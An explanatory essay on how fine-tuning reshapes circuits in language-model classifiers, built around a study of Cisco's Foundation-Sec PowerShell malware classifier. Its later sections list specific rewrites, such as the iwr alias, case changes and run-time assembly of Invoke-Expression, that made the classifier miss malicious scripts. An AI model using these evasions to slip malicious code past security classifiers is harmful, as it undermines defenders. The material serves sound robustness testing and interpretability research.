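# How fine-tuning can turn circuits inherited from a base model into brittle token-level rules

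## What fine-tuning could change inside a classifier, and how to tell

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a vast general collection of writing and code, after which it can do many things passably. An organisation that needs one thing done well often trains such a model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model before it is called the base model. Often the job is classification, in which the tuned model reads an input and picks one of a fixed set of labels, such as "favourable" or "unfavourable" for a film review, or "malicious" or "benign" for a computer script.

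Fine-tuning usually improves a classifier's score on test examples, but the score doesn't show how the model changed internally. Training may have built a detector that the base model lacked, or it may have adjusted existing circuits and, in doing so, tied the decision to particular words. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) argues that the second happened in a security model that labels scripts written in PowerShell, the Windows command language. Evaluating such a claim requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at a label and how researchers intervene in that process.

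### From text to a yes-or-no label

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing two types of component. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the positions up to the current one and passes a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes heads as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often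 transforming it or retrieving stored facts. Researchers name heads by layer and number, so L12H15 is head 15 of layer 12.

Neither type of component overwrites what it reads. Each adds its output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream, and every later component reads from the same stream. If one ignores some rescaling between layers, the vector that comes out at the top is a plain sum:

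final vector = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The last step turns this vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A classifier needs only two of them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, made the small model GPT-2 into a judge of film reviews by ending each prompt with two lettered options, A for negative and B for positive, and then comparing the logits of "A" and "B" at the final position. Subtracting one from the other gives the logit margin. For a malware classifier with final vector z, it is

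margin = z · (u_malicious − u_benign),

where each u is the output weight vector for one label's token. A positive margin means "malicious", a negative one "benign". Because z is a sum, the margin also breaks up, near enough, into a contribution from each head and each MLP. Most of the experiments on fine-tuned classifiers lean on that fact.

### What the training adjusts

Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and lets every one of them move. For very large models this is expensive, and many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition beside it:

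h = Wx + BAx

Here x is the matrix's input vector and h is its output vector. If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with r much smaller than d or k. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536 at r = 8. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model computes exactly what the base model does when training begins. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, with r = 4, which cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

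A low-rank edit could still create something new, because the rank limits how each matrix can change, not what a stack of slightly changed matrices computes together. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues trained only the attention weights and froze the MLPs, but a frozen MLP still produces different outputs when the attention heads before it change its inputs. The training method makes some explanations more plausible than others, but testing them requires evidence from the tuned model.

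### Two classifiers with the same test score

In an invented example, two classifiers check scripts for three cues: a particular command name, a suspicious web address, and code that downloads something and then runs it. Each classifier adds up the weights of the cues it finds and subtracts 2. The weights are 1, 1.5 and 1.5 in the first classifier and 3, 0.5 and 0.5 in the second.

| Script (invented) | Margin, first classifier | Margin, second classifier |
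|---|---|---|
| All three cues present | 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 2 | 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 2 |
| No cue present | −2 | −2 |
| Command name rewritten, other two cues present | 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1 |

Suppose that malicious scripts in the ordinary test data contain all three cues and benign ones contain none. Both classifiers then score 100%, with identical margins. Now suppose someone rewrites the command in a malicious script in a different form that does the same thing. The first classifier still detects the script, but by a smaller margin, and the second classifies it as benign.

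The command name is an indicator token, a word or word piece that is correlated with a label in the training data. The change of wording is a behaviour-preserving rewrite: it doesn't change what the script does, so the correct label stays the same. Such rewrites are easy in PowerShell, where `iwr` is a built-in alias for the command `Invoke-WebRequest`. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without defining the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Command names are a less clear-cut case, because a command that fetches files from the internet is real evidence about a script. The name becomes a shortcut when the classifier's decision depends on its spelling.

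The example depends on its assumption about the data. A benign script containing the command name but none of the other cues would score −1 with the first classifier and +1 with the second, so a test set with enough such scripts would expose the difference. But test sets drawn from the same source as the training data tend to consist of inputs written in the usual form, in which the cues occur together. Finding the difference therefore requires either writing unusual inputs by hand or examining the classifiers' internals. Examining the internals works here even on ordinary scripts, because neutralising the command name lowers the margin by 1 in the first classifier and by 3 in the second.

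### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

Researchers cannot understand a real model by reading three weights, so they change something inside it and measure how the margin changes. The basic technique is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its internal activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace the activation of one component, such as an MLP, with the stored one and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the text mentions. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry that information. Components that handle only grammar do not show up, because both prompts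 are in English and both ask for a place. A variant, path patching, changes only the connection between two chosen components.

Ablation is less targeted than patching. It replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, which removes everything the component was doing, relevant or not. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching for that reason, and because ablation tends to push the model further into states it never reaches on real text.

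The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Patching uses a clean input that shows the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour breaks without its clean activation. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is *sufficient* to bring the behaviour back. The answers can differ. If a later component fires only when heads A and B both supply a signal, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour but restoring A alone does nothing, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If either signal is enough, A is sufficient but not necessary, because restoring A brings the behaviour back, while corrupting A changes nothing as long as B still works.

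Researchers have observed the either-or arrangement in backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then take over its function. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the margin would reduce the margin by only 0.6. A small drop after ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing.

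All of this depends on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit margin most because components add to it directly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, and accuracy doesn't change until the decision flips. But damage that makes the model less certain in general also moves the margin towards zero, which can look like the loss of a specific signal.

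A set of components that, with the connections between them, causally produces a behaviour is a circuit. To grade one, researchers disable everything outside it and compare what is left with the full model:

faithfulness = performance of the circuit alone ÷ performance of the full model

If the full model's average margin is 4 and the circuit alone reaches 3, faithfulness is 0.75. The ratio can exceed 1 because some heads reduce the margin, and a circuit that leaves them out can overshoot the full model. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that counts overshoot as error, 1 − |F(M) − F(C)| ÷ F(M), where F(M) is the performance of the model and F(C) that of the circuit. A circuit that reached 5 in the example would score 1.25 on the plain ratio and 0.75 on this version. A high score on either version doesn't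 show that the model is good at the task. On most of their arithmetic tasks, Wang and colleagues found circuits above 80% faithful in a base model that mostly answered wrongly. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Three accounts of what fine-tuning does

**It creates a new circuit.** If so, the components that carry the decision in the tuned model had little effect on the same task in the base model, or had some other function there. Restoring the base model's weights in those components should then destroy the behaviour. The closest we have to support comes from Wang and colleagues, who chose arithmetic problems that the base models did badly on, so that there was something to learn. Most of the components still stayed in the circuit, while the connections between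 them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Wang and colleagues call the result a new circuit, but it could equally be described as mostly old components with changed connections.

**Fine-tuning could make an inherited circuit depend on fewer components.** The components do the same job before and after, but fewer of them account for most of the circuit's effect. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, on science questions and searched for the circuit before and after. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked answers, shrank the circuit from 297 attention heads to about 265 and produced a tight cluster of heads that were each both highly necessary and highly sufficient. Further training by reinforcement learning, which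 rewards correct answers, left a circuit of about 296 heads with no such cluster.

The shrinkage is evidence of concentration, but the evidence of inheritance in the same experiment is weaker than it looks. The supervised circuit kept about 52% of the base circuit's heads, and a random draw of 265 of the model's 576 heads would include 46% of the base circuit. The total of 576 is inferred from the base circuit's 51.6% share of all heads. The reinforcement-learning figure is more convincing, at 68% against a chance level of about 51%.

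Even when a tuned model and its base share more components than chance would predict, those components may not do the same work in both. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and found that circuits built from heads and whole MLPs share most of their parts even when the tasks are unrelated. With one common extraction method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. A tuned model and its base may therefore share components because those components serve every task. Sharkey and colleagues add that heads and layers are not natural units, since one head can do several unrelated things.

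Better tests move activations or weights between the two models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching. If a component has kept its function, its activation from one model should still work when patched into the other. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, moved weights instead. They studied why chat models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B", and traced the effect largely to a few attention heads. When they copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads (the matrices that govern where a head attends and what it outputs) into the tuned model, its tendency to switch answers barely changed. To check that copying weights can affect this tendency, they moved a tuned model's early layers into the base model, and the tendency rose. So tuning had not put the behaviour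 into the heads' query and output weights, and must have changed something else, probably what reaches the heads.

**Fine-tuning could keep the circuit and change how particular tokens affect it.** The same components respond in both models, but a given word moves the margin by a different amount or in the other direction. The test is to neutralise the word in the same scripts in both models and compare how far the margin shifts. If the first invented classifier were the base model and the second its tuned descendant, the shift would grow from 1 to 3, and rewriting the command name would make only the descendant misclassify the script. A second experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows that a little training can change what drives a circuit, although it concerns the format of a conversation rather than single words. Their base model, Llama-3.1-8B, seldom followed hints in chat format. LoRA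 training on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint, raised the rate to that of a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads, which they had identified in a different tuned version of Llama, reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Resetting random heads reversed at most 3%.

These accounts are mostly compatible. A single component can't be both inherited and created by fine-tuning, but a tuned model can use an inherited head alongside a new one. Concentration and changed token meanings can also occur together, but they need separate measurements because concentration concerns which components carry the decision, while changed meanings concern which words trigger those components. A model could rely on fewer heads and still treat every word as its base model did. The invented classifiers differ only in how they treat words, and their weights don't show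 how many heads do the adding. Fetterman argues for inheritance, concentration and changed meanings together in the PowerShell model, so each needs its own evidence.

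## The PowerShell classifier: a circuit shared with Llama

Fetterman compares two chat models of the same size and design. Cisco, the network equipment company, made Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct (Foundation-Sec) for security work. Meta made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Llama-Instruct) as a general assistant, and Fetterman treats it as Foundation-Sec's base model. Both have 32 layers of 32 attention heads and split text into the same tokens, so a head such as L12H15 has an exact counterpart in the other model. Fetterman is a security researcher at Cisco and is therefore studying the company's own product. The conclusions are unflattering to Foundation-Sec, and outsiders can repeat the experiments because both models' weights are public.

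### Malicious and benign scripts with the same commands

Attackers and administrators use the same PowerShell commands. A line that downloads a file and runs it can install a printer driver or a password stealer. In a post about the study, Cisco lists `IEX`, `DownloadString`, `Invoke-WebRequest` and `-EncodedCommand` as appearing in both kinds of script. Splunk's *Defending at Machine-Speed* describes the same difficulty for human analysts, who must investigate a script's context to judge its intent. A classifier that only memorised suspicious names would catch the attacks but also flag a good deal of administrative code.

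An untuned general model makes similar errors. *Defending at Machine Speed*, Fetterman's follow-up with almost the same title, tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 500 malicious and 500 benign scripts. Its recall was 1.00, so it caught practically every malicious script. Its precision was 0.78, so 22% of its alarms were false, or about 140 of the 500 benign scripts. Putting six labelled examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 86% to 92%. The Llama family could evidently recognise malicious PowerShell without any security training, but was less reliable at recognising benign scripts.

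For the circuit study, Fetterman began with 2,556 labelled scripts from earlier academic work, about half of them malicious, and capped their length at 12,000 characters so that a few very long scripts would not dominate. The experiments use pairs of scripts, one malicious and one benign, that are similar in length and contain the same suspicious command. The pairs fall into seven families, one for each command.

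Both scripts in a pair contain the same command, so patching should skip components that only detect its name and find those that distinguish malicious uses from harmless ones. But the scripts can also differ in their web addresses, file paths, variable names and general style, whereas "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" differ by a single name. The experiment can therefore locate components that carry some difference between the scripts without showing which difference it is. It is also poorly suited to showing how much a verdict depends on the command's name, since the name is the same in both scripts.

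From 380 candidate pairs, Fetterman kept the 293 in which the classifier labeled both scripts correctly before any intervention. This makes the results easy to interpret, because any changed verdict on a malicious script is a new error. It also excludes nearly a quarter of the candidates and limits the results to scripts that the classifier handles well. The 293 pairs contain only 456 different scripts, rather than 586, so some scripts appear more than once and the sample is less independent than its size suggests.

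### Finding the route

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which tries components one at a time to suggest a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, which changes a set of components together to check a hypothesis. Fetterman's exploratory results suggested a group of heads in layer 0, especially L0H11 and L0H9, which Fetterman presents as leads rather than final evidence. Tests on the 293 pairs then supported a narrower route from L0H11 to three heads in layer 12 (L12H15, L12H5 and L12H4). A group of four layer-12 heads, these three plus L12H28, had a slightly stronger average effect.

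L0H11 is in the first layer, so it reads token embeddings that no earlier layer has changed. It can respond to which tokens occur and where, but not to anything the model has computed about them. The heads in layer 12 read a residual stream that twelve earlier layers have written to, so they can pass on much more processed information.

For the same reason, patching a layer-12 head also carries over what the earlier layers computed on the other script. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit in which patching one late neuron restores the whole behaviour, even though the behaviour also needs an earlier head. A strong effect in layer 12 therefore shows that evidence passes through those heads, but not where in the model it originated. The link back to L0H11 needs its own test, so the route that includes that link is the more informative of the two.

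It would help if the pairs used to find the route were clearly separate from those used to check it. Fetterman lists "a more independent validation design" among the next steps.

### A large fall in the margin and few changed verdicts

The test replaces the route's activations on a malicious script with those from its benign partner. In this study, a malicious verdict is a decision to block the script. Replacing the activations on the route from L0H11 to the three layer-12 heads lowered the average margin by 77%, from 4.71 to 1.10, but changed only 87 of the 293 verdicts (30%).

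Both figures can be right because a verdict changes only when the fall is larger than that script's own starting margin. Ten invented scripts reproduce the pattern almost exactly:

| Invented scripts | Margin before | Fall | Margin after | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven clear-cut ones, each | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Malicious |
| Three borderline ones, each | 1.7 | 2.7 | −1.0 | Benign |
| Average of all ten | 4.71 | 3.61 | 1.10 | 3 of 10 changed |

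The clear-cut scripts lose more than the borderline ones and keep their verdict all the same.

Whether the margin or accuracy deserves more weight depends on the claim. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the margin mainly for exploring, and they accept accuracy as a good measure for confirming a circuit because getting the answer right is what matters in the end. This route carries most of the difference in margin between the malicious scripts and their benign partners, so it is fair to call it the main path for the decision. It is not the only path, because Foundation-Sec still labels 206 of 293 scripts correctly while the route is carrying benign information. Other heads or MLPs must supply enough evidence to decide those cases.

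Fetterman describes the patching results as evidence that the route is *sufficient*, and uses ablation to judge whether heads are *necessary*. By Heimersheim and Nanda's definitions, this patching also tests necessity, because it puts benign activations into a run that shows the malicious verdict. Fetterman interprets a larger fall in the family results as stronger dependence on the route, which is a claim about necessity.

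The word "sufficient" is defensible if it means that benign activations in the route are enough to make a malicious script pass as benign. In that sense, the route was sufficient for 87 scripts and insufficient for 206. Testing whether it is sufficient for *detection* would require copying the route's activations from the malicious script into the benign run and checking whether the model then classifies the benign script as malicious. Neither test would give a faithfulness score, because everything outside the route stays active in both.

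### Differences between command families

The averages conceal large differences between the seven families. These are the results for the route from L0H11 to the three layer-12 heads, with counts worked out from Fetterman's rates:

| Command | What it does | Pairs | Average fall in margin | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `DownloadFile` | Saves a file from the internet | 146 | 4.84 | 29 (20%) |
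| `DownloadString` | Fetches text from the internet into memory | 43 | 3.77 | 19 (44%) |
| `FromBase64String` | Decodes text stored in Base64, a plain-character encoding | 35 | 1.19 | 13 (37%) |
| `IEX` | Short name for `Invoke-Expression` | 25 | 3.03 | 8 (32%) |
| `Invoke-WebRequest` | Requests a page or file from the internet | 19 | 1.92 | 9 (47%) |
| `Invoke-Expression` | Runs a piece of text as code | 18 | 1.46 | 9 (50%) |
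| `-EncodedCommand` | Passes PowerShell a script encoded in Base64 | 7 | 1.41 | 0 |

`DownloadFile` accounts for half the pairs and two-thirds of the total fall, so the overall average mostly reflects `DownloadFile` scripts. Without them, the average fall drops from 3.61 to 2.40, but the share of changed verdicts rises from 30% to 39%. `DownloadFile` has the largest fall but nearly the lowest rate of changed verdicts. `Invoke-Expression` has the highest rate, though its fall is less than a third as large. Most `DownloadFile` scripts must therefore start far from the threshold, and many `Invoke-Expression` scripts close to it.

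`Invoke-Expression` and `IEX` are two names for the same command, but the drop for `IEX` is twice as large. The spelling may affect how strongly the route responds. But the two names were tested on different sets of scripts, so it could equally be that people who write `IEX` write scripts that differ in other ways.

The evidence is weakest for the `-EncodedCommand` family. None of its verdicts changed under any of the four versions of the route that Fetterman tried, and the falls ranged only from 0.99 to 1.41. This may be because the payload is encoded, which leaves a head in layer 0 few readable words to respond to, so the model may have to classify such scripts by other means. But the family has only seven pairs, and if the true rate of changed verdicts were the overall 30%, all seven would still show no change about 8% of the time. The results therefore do not establish whether the model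 uses the route for this family.

A smaller problem is that Fetterman defines two of the four versions of the route, "Top-5" and "H2-free", as the same set of L12H15, L12H5, L12H4 and L12H28. Their results differ, so they can't be the same set. "Top-5" probably also included L12H2, which the written definition omits. That would fit its name and Fetterman's remark that L12H2 helps in some ablations but weakens the patching effect, since "H2-free" changes about 87 verdicts over all 293 pairs and "Top-5" changes 78.

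As listed, the fourth version, "H28-free", lacks L12H5 as well as L12H28, so its weaker results (55 changed verdicts) don't isolate L12H28's contribution. None of this affects the main route, whose family results add up to exactly the published totals.

### The same early head and the same layer in Llama

Fetterman then traced the same decision in Llama-Instruct. L0H11 was again the most frequent early head, appearing in 14 of 18 discovery pairs, and layer 12 was again the strongest late layer. Within that layer, Foundation-Sec relies mostly on L12H15, followed by L12H5, L12H4 and L12H28, while the leading heads in Llama-Instruct are L12H28, L12H4 and L12H3.

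This overlap is the evidence for inheritance. A search through 1,024 heads returned the same early head, L0H11, and the same layer, 12 of 32, in both models. Fetterman gives no matching count of how often L0H11 recurred in Foundation-Sec. Two of the three leading Llama heads in layer 12 are also among Foundation-Sec's four, which would happen only about 3.5% of the time if each set were drawn at random from the layer. The overlap also agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they tuned models on arithmetic. The earliest layers of the circuit barely changed, and most of the altered connections were in the middle layers, the region that includes layer 12.

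The overlap doesn't establish whether these heads form a PowerShell detector, because, as Li and Subramani warn, circuits for unrelated tasks share many of their parts. L12H4 and L12H28 might carry the answer to any question with two possible labels, in which case both models would also use them to classify phishing emails or film reviews. Tracing an unrelated yes-or-no task in both models, or patching activations from one model into the other, would show how much of the shared route is specific to PowerShell.

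The evidence for concentration comes from patching larger and larger sets of heads on a smaller group of 74 pairs:

| Heads patched | Foundation-Sec: verdicts changed | Llama-Instruct: verdicts changed | Llama-Instruct: average fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal route | 24 of 74 | 11 of 74 | 4.87 |
| Stronger route | about 25 of 74 | 18 of 74 | 5.45 |
| Broad bundle | about 25 of 74 | 36 of 74 | 6.16 |

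In Foundation-Sec, the minimal route has nearly the full effect of the broad bundle. In Llama-Instruct, each enlargement changes more verdicts, as we would expect if the computation is spread over more heads.

However, the counts of changed verdicts exaggerate the contrast between the models. Llama-Instruct starts with an average margin of 8.15 on malicious scripts, compared with 3.75 for Foundation-Sec, so its margin generally has to fall much further before a verdict changes. Going from the stronger route to the broad bundle adds only 0.71 to the average fall but doubles the changed verdicts from 18 to 36, presumably because the stronger route had left many scripts just above the threshold.

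Measuring the fall as a share of the starting margin reduces this distortion. The three Llama sets remove 60%, 67% and 76% of the margin. Foundation-Sec's minimal route removes 77%, although that figure comes from the full 293 pairs rather than the 74. By this measure, it takes the broad bundle in Llama-Instruct to match what a few heads do in Foundation-Sec. This is fairer evidence of concentration than the counts of verdicts.

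Fetterman reports a fall of 5.45 for Llama-Instruct and 3.82 for Foundation-Sec on comparable routes, so concentration does not mean that Foundation-Sec's route became stronger in absolute terms. The comparison may be uneven, because the Llama figure comes from the 74 pairs, while 3.82 almost exactly matches the average for Foundation-Sec's four-head bundle over all 293 pairs. If training concentrated the circuit, it gave a few heads a larger share of a smaller total.

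Foundation-Sec was also more accurate than Llama-Instruct. When prompted to judge each script's overall purpose, it labelled all 148 scripts in the 74 pairs correctly. Llama-Instruct labelled 95.3% correctly, and its seven errors were benign scripts that it flagged as malicious. Together with the larger margins, these false alarms suggest that Llama-Instruct leans towards "malicious" more than Foundation-Sec does.

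Foundation-Sec's perfect score is less impressive if the 74 pairs come from the 293, because the filter had already removed the pairs with mistakes. Fetterman writes that both models classified the filtered scripts correctly at the start, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's seven errors unless the change of prompt caused them.

### Where Foundation-Sec came from

According to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025), Cisco made its first security model, Foundation-Sec-8B, from Llama-3.1-8B. Meta had trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict text but not yet to chat, and Cisco continued that training on a collection of security documents. The technical reports thus describe a different history from the one we have assumed so far, following Fetterman, in which Cisco made Foundation-Sec from Llama-Instruct.

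Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) then turned Foundation-Sec-8B into a chat model with their own instruction training, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. They benchmark the model against Llama-Instruct. The model's Hugging Face page, *Foundation Sec 8B Instruct*, also lists Llama-3.1-8B as the base model.

Llama-Instruct comes from the same base model but was fine-tuned differently. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fine-tuned its pretrained model on example answers and then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

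| Model | Made from | Training added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | Meta's instruction and preference training |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Cisco's further pretraining on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B | Cisco's instruction and preference training |

Llama-Instruct is therefore closer to a sibling of Cisco's Foundation-Sec than to a parent, and Foundation-Sec inherited none of the weight changes Meta made to turn its pretrained model into an assistant.

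Inheritance remains a good explanation after this correction. Two companies trained Llama-3.1-8B separately, on different data, and both resulting models use L0H11 and layer 12 to classify PowerShell. The simplest explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B already had this structure. It could also have had only a weak tendency that grew stronger in both models, and the shared route would still be inherited. It seems less likely that both training programmes built the same route independently in the same places. The evidence for the route in Llama-3.1-8B remains indirect until someone traces the decision in that model.

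The claim that fine-tuning concentrated the circuit has weaker support, because a difference between sibling models doesn't show which one changed. For example, a small set of heads might remove 60% of the margin in Llama-Instruct and 77% in Foundation-Sec. If the figure in their common ancestor was 60%, Cisco's training concentrated the circuit. If it was 77%, Meta's training spread the circuit out and Cisco's left it unchanged. If it was 68%, both companies' training changed it, in opposite directions. Fetterman's data fit all three cases equally well. The switch of leading head from L12H28 to L12H15 could likewise reflect a change in either model or in both.

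Fetterman presents the results as a caution about small, task-specific fine-tuning, but Foundation-Sec's pretraining on 5.1 billion tokens was neither small nor task-specific. Cisco's post says that the company tuned the model for general security knowledge and not explicitly for PowerShell classification. Kassianik and colleagues say that they did not design or optimise the model for coding tasks, and they list security-related coding as future work. PowerShell classification is thus a side effect of Foundation-Sec's training, and the study can't show what happens when a team trains a model directly on labelled scripts.

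If Cisco's training did change how the model treats particular commands, the change more likely came from the further pretraining than from the instruction training. Weerawardhena and colleagues held that instruction training should not try to add new security knowledge, and relied mainly on the pretraining for it. Kassianik and colleagues gave extra weight in that pretraining to documents about attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures. Such documents probably mention commands like `Invoke-WebRequest` more often in accounts of attacks than in instructions for administrators, which could teach a model to associate the names with malice. This is a conjecture, and neither report tests it.

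Running the same patching experiment on the two missing models, Llama-3.1-8B and Foundation-Sec-8B, would settle much of this. Llama-3.1-8B would show what the ancestor's circuit looked like, and Foundation-Sec-8B would separate the effect of Cisco's pretraining from that of its instruction training. Neither model reliably follows instructions, but the prompt can include five worked examples, as Kassianik and colleagues did in their own evaluations, and the experiment can still measure the margin between two label tokens.

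## The PowerShell classifier: the rewrites it misses

Fetterman's second experiment tests how much Foundation-Sec's verdict depends on a command's spelling, which the patching experiments could not show. It changes the wording of malicious scripts without changing their behaviour. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153 rewritten scripts, and Llama-Instruct missed none.

Fetterman argues that security training tied the verdict to particular spellings. A simpler possibility is that Llama-Instruct calls more scripts malicious in general, so a rewrite has to remove more evidence before the model misses a malicious script.

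### How the test works

Each test starts from a malicious script, the seed, that the model classifies correctly. Fetterman rewrites the seed and runs the model on the rewritten script. Since the model caught the seed, a miss on the rewritten script must come from the changes. All the seeds are malicious, so the tests measure misses but not false alarms.

The test is fair only if the variant still does what the seed did. According to Cisco's post, an accepted variant had to keep the seed's web addresses, command targets and arguments, and way of launching other programs. If part of the script was encoded, the variant also had to keep an equivalent encoded command. Each variant also had to pass either a parse check, which confirms that PowerShell can read the script, or a manual check.

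PowerShell's documentation largely confirms that two kinds of rewrite preserve what a script does. The first replaces a command with its alias, such as `iwr`, which Microsoft's reference page *Invoke-WebRequest* lists as that command's alias on all platforms. The second changes the case of letters. Microsoft's *about case sensitivity* explains that PowerShell ignores case when it looks up its own commands and aliases, on every operating system. But case can matter elsewhere in a script. File paths are case-sensitive on most systems other than Windows, and changing the case of one letter in Base64 text changes what it decodes to. A safe rewrite therefore changes the case of only the command's name.

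The remaining kinds are harder to check by eye. Some variants never contain the command's name in one piece and assemble it while the script runs. Others call the command or method indirectly, through another PowerShell feature. Fetterman sorted the variants into three tiers:

| Tier | Kinds of rewrite | Foundation-Sec missed | Llama-Instruct missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Aliases, indirect calls and similar changes | 6 of 44 (14%) | 0 of 44 |
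| Reconstructive | Commands or strings assembled at run time | 4 of 46 (9%) | 0 of 46 |
| Case | Changed letter case | 9 of 63 (14%) | 0 of 63 |

### Misses in groups of four

The percentages suggest that each tier is a little harder than ordinary scripts. Sorting the same results by technique gives a different impression:

| Rewrite | Foundation-Sec missed |
|---|---|
| `Invoke-WebRequest` replaced by `iwr` | 4 of 4 |
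| `DownloadString` called indirectly | 2 of 6 |
| `Invoke-Expression` assembled from pieces of text | 4 of 4 |
| `Invoke-Expression` in alternating capital and small letters | 4 of 4 |
| `Invoke-Expression` in small letters | 1 of 4 |
| `IEX` with changed case | 4 of 4 |
| All other rewrites | 0 of 127 |

Four techniques defeated Foundation-Sec every time, and most of the others never did. The overall miss rate of 12% therefore depends on how many variants of each technique Fetterman included, and more aliases would have raised it. Fetterman treats the misses as counterexamples and priorities for further testing, not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

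Foundation-Sec fails on particular combinations of command and rewrite, but evidently not on unusual text in general. It caught variants that break up a command's name with PowerShell's escape character or rebuild it from Base64. It missed `Invoke-Expression` in alternating capitals, which is easy to read, so the misses don't depend on how well a rewrite hides the command from a human reader. It also caught every `Invoke-WebRequest` variant with changed case but missed every one that used the alias.

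Groups of four are small, so even a unanimous result leaves the true rate uncertain. *SkillVetBench* (2026) tests detectors for malicious "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its detector caught 78 of 78 malicious skills, and the paper reports a 95% Wilson interval so that readers don't conclude it never misses. When all n trials have the same outcome, the lower end of this interval is n ÷ (n + 3.84), which is about 95% for 78 of 78 but only 51% for 4 of 4.

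Foundation-Sec's true miss rate on `iwr` variants could therefore be anywhere from about half to all of them. Llama-Instruct missed none of the same four variants, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 49%. Any one group barely separates the models. Pooling all 153 variants gives Llama-Instruct an upper limit of 2.4%, but that calculation wrongly treats the variants as independent, when Fetterman built several of them from similar scripts with similar techniques. If the three `Invoke-Expression` groups share the same four seed scripts, as their equal size suggests, then those four scripts account for nine of the 19 misses.

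Four variants are enough to prove that Foundation-Sec has a weakness, since it fails on these scripts and Llama-Instruct succeeds on exactly the same text. They are too few to rank the techniques by danger or to show that the techniques that produced no misses are safe. One of these that Fetterman tried on only four scripts could still evade the classifier nearly half the time.

### What happens inside the model

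Fetterman found that much of the malicious evidence was still present inside the model when it missed a rewrite. On the missed `iwr` variants, the layer-12 heads that normally carry this evidence remained active. On the missed variants that assemble `Invoke-Expression` at run time, patching the attention components changed all four verdicts, so those components still affected the outcome.

Fetterman attributes the misses to the MLPs in layers 0 to 12. By layer 13, these MLPs have turned a push towards "malicious" in the residual stream into a push towards "benign". In Llama-Instruct, the signal at that layer still pushes towards "malicious" for the same scripts.

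Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a seed the heads add 3 to the malicious side and the MLPs add 1, for a total of 4. On the variant the heads still add 3, but the MLPs now subtract 5, so the total is −2 and the classifier wrongly labels the variant benign.

Fetterman calls this signal reversal, but most of the MLPs involved run too early to reverse the output of the layer-12 heads. In each layer of these models, the heads run before the MLP, so of the thirteen MLPs from layer 0 to layer 12, only the last can respond to that output. The other twelve can either change what those heads read or write something to the stream that outweighs their output.

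Fetterman found that no one MLP explains the reversal, and describes a collective contribution from layers 0 to 12. That sounds more like evidence being outweighed than inverted, and Fetterman refers to "a competing signal" for the run-time variants. For the alias variants, Fetterman also leaves open whether the evidence from the rest of the script is inverted or partly lost.

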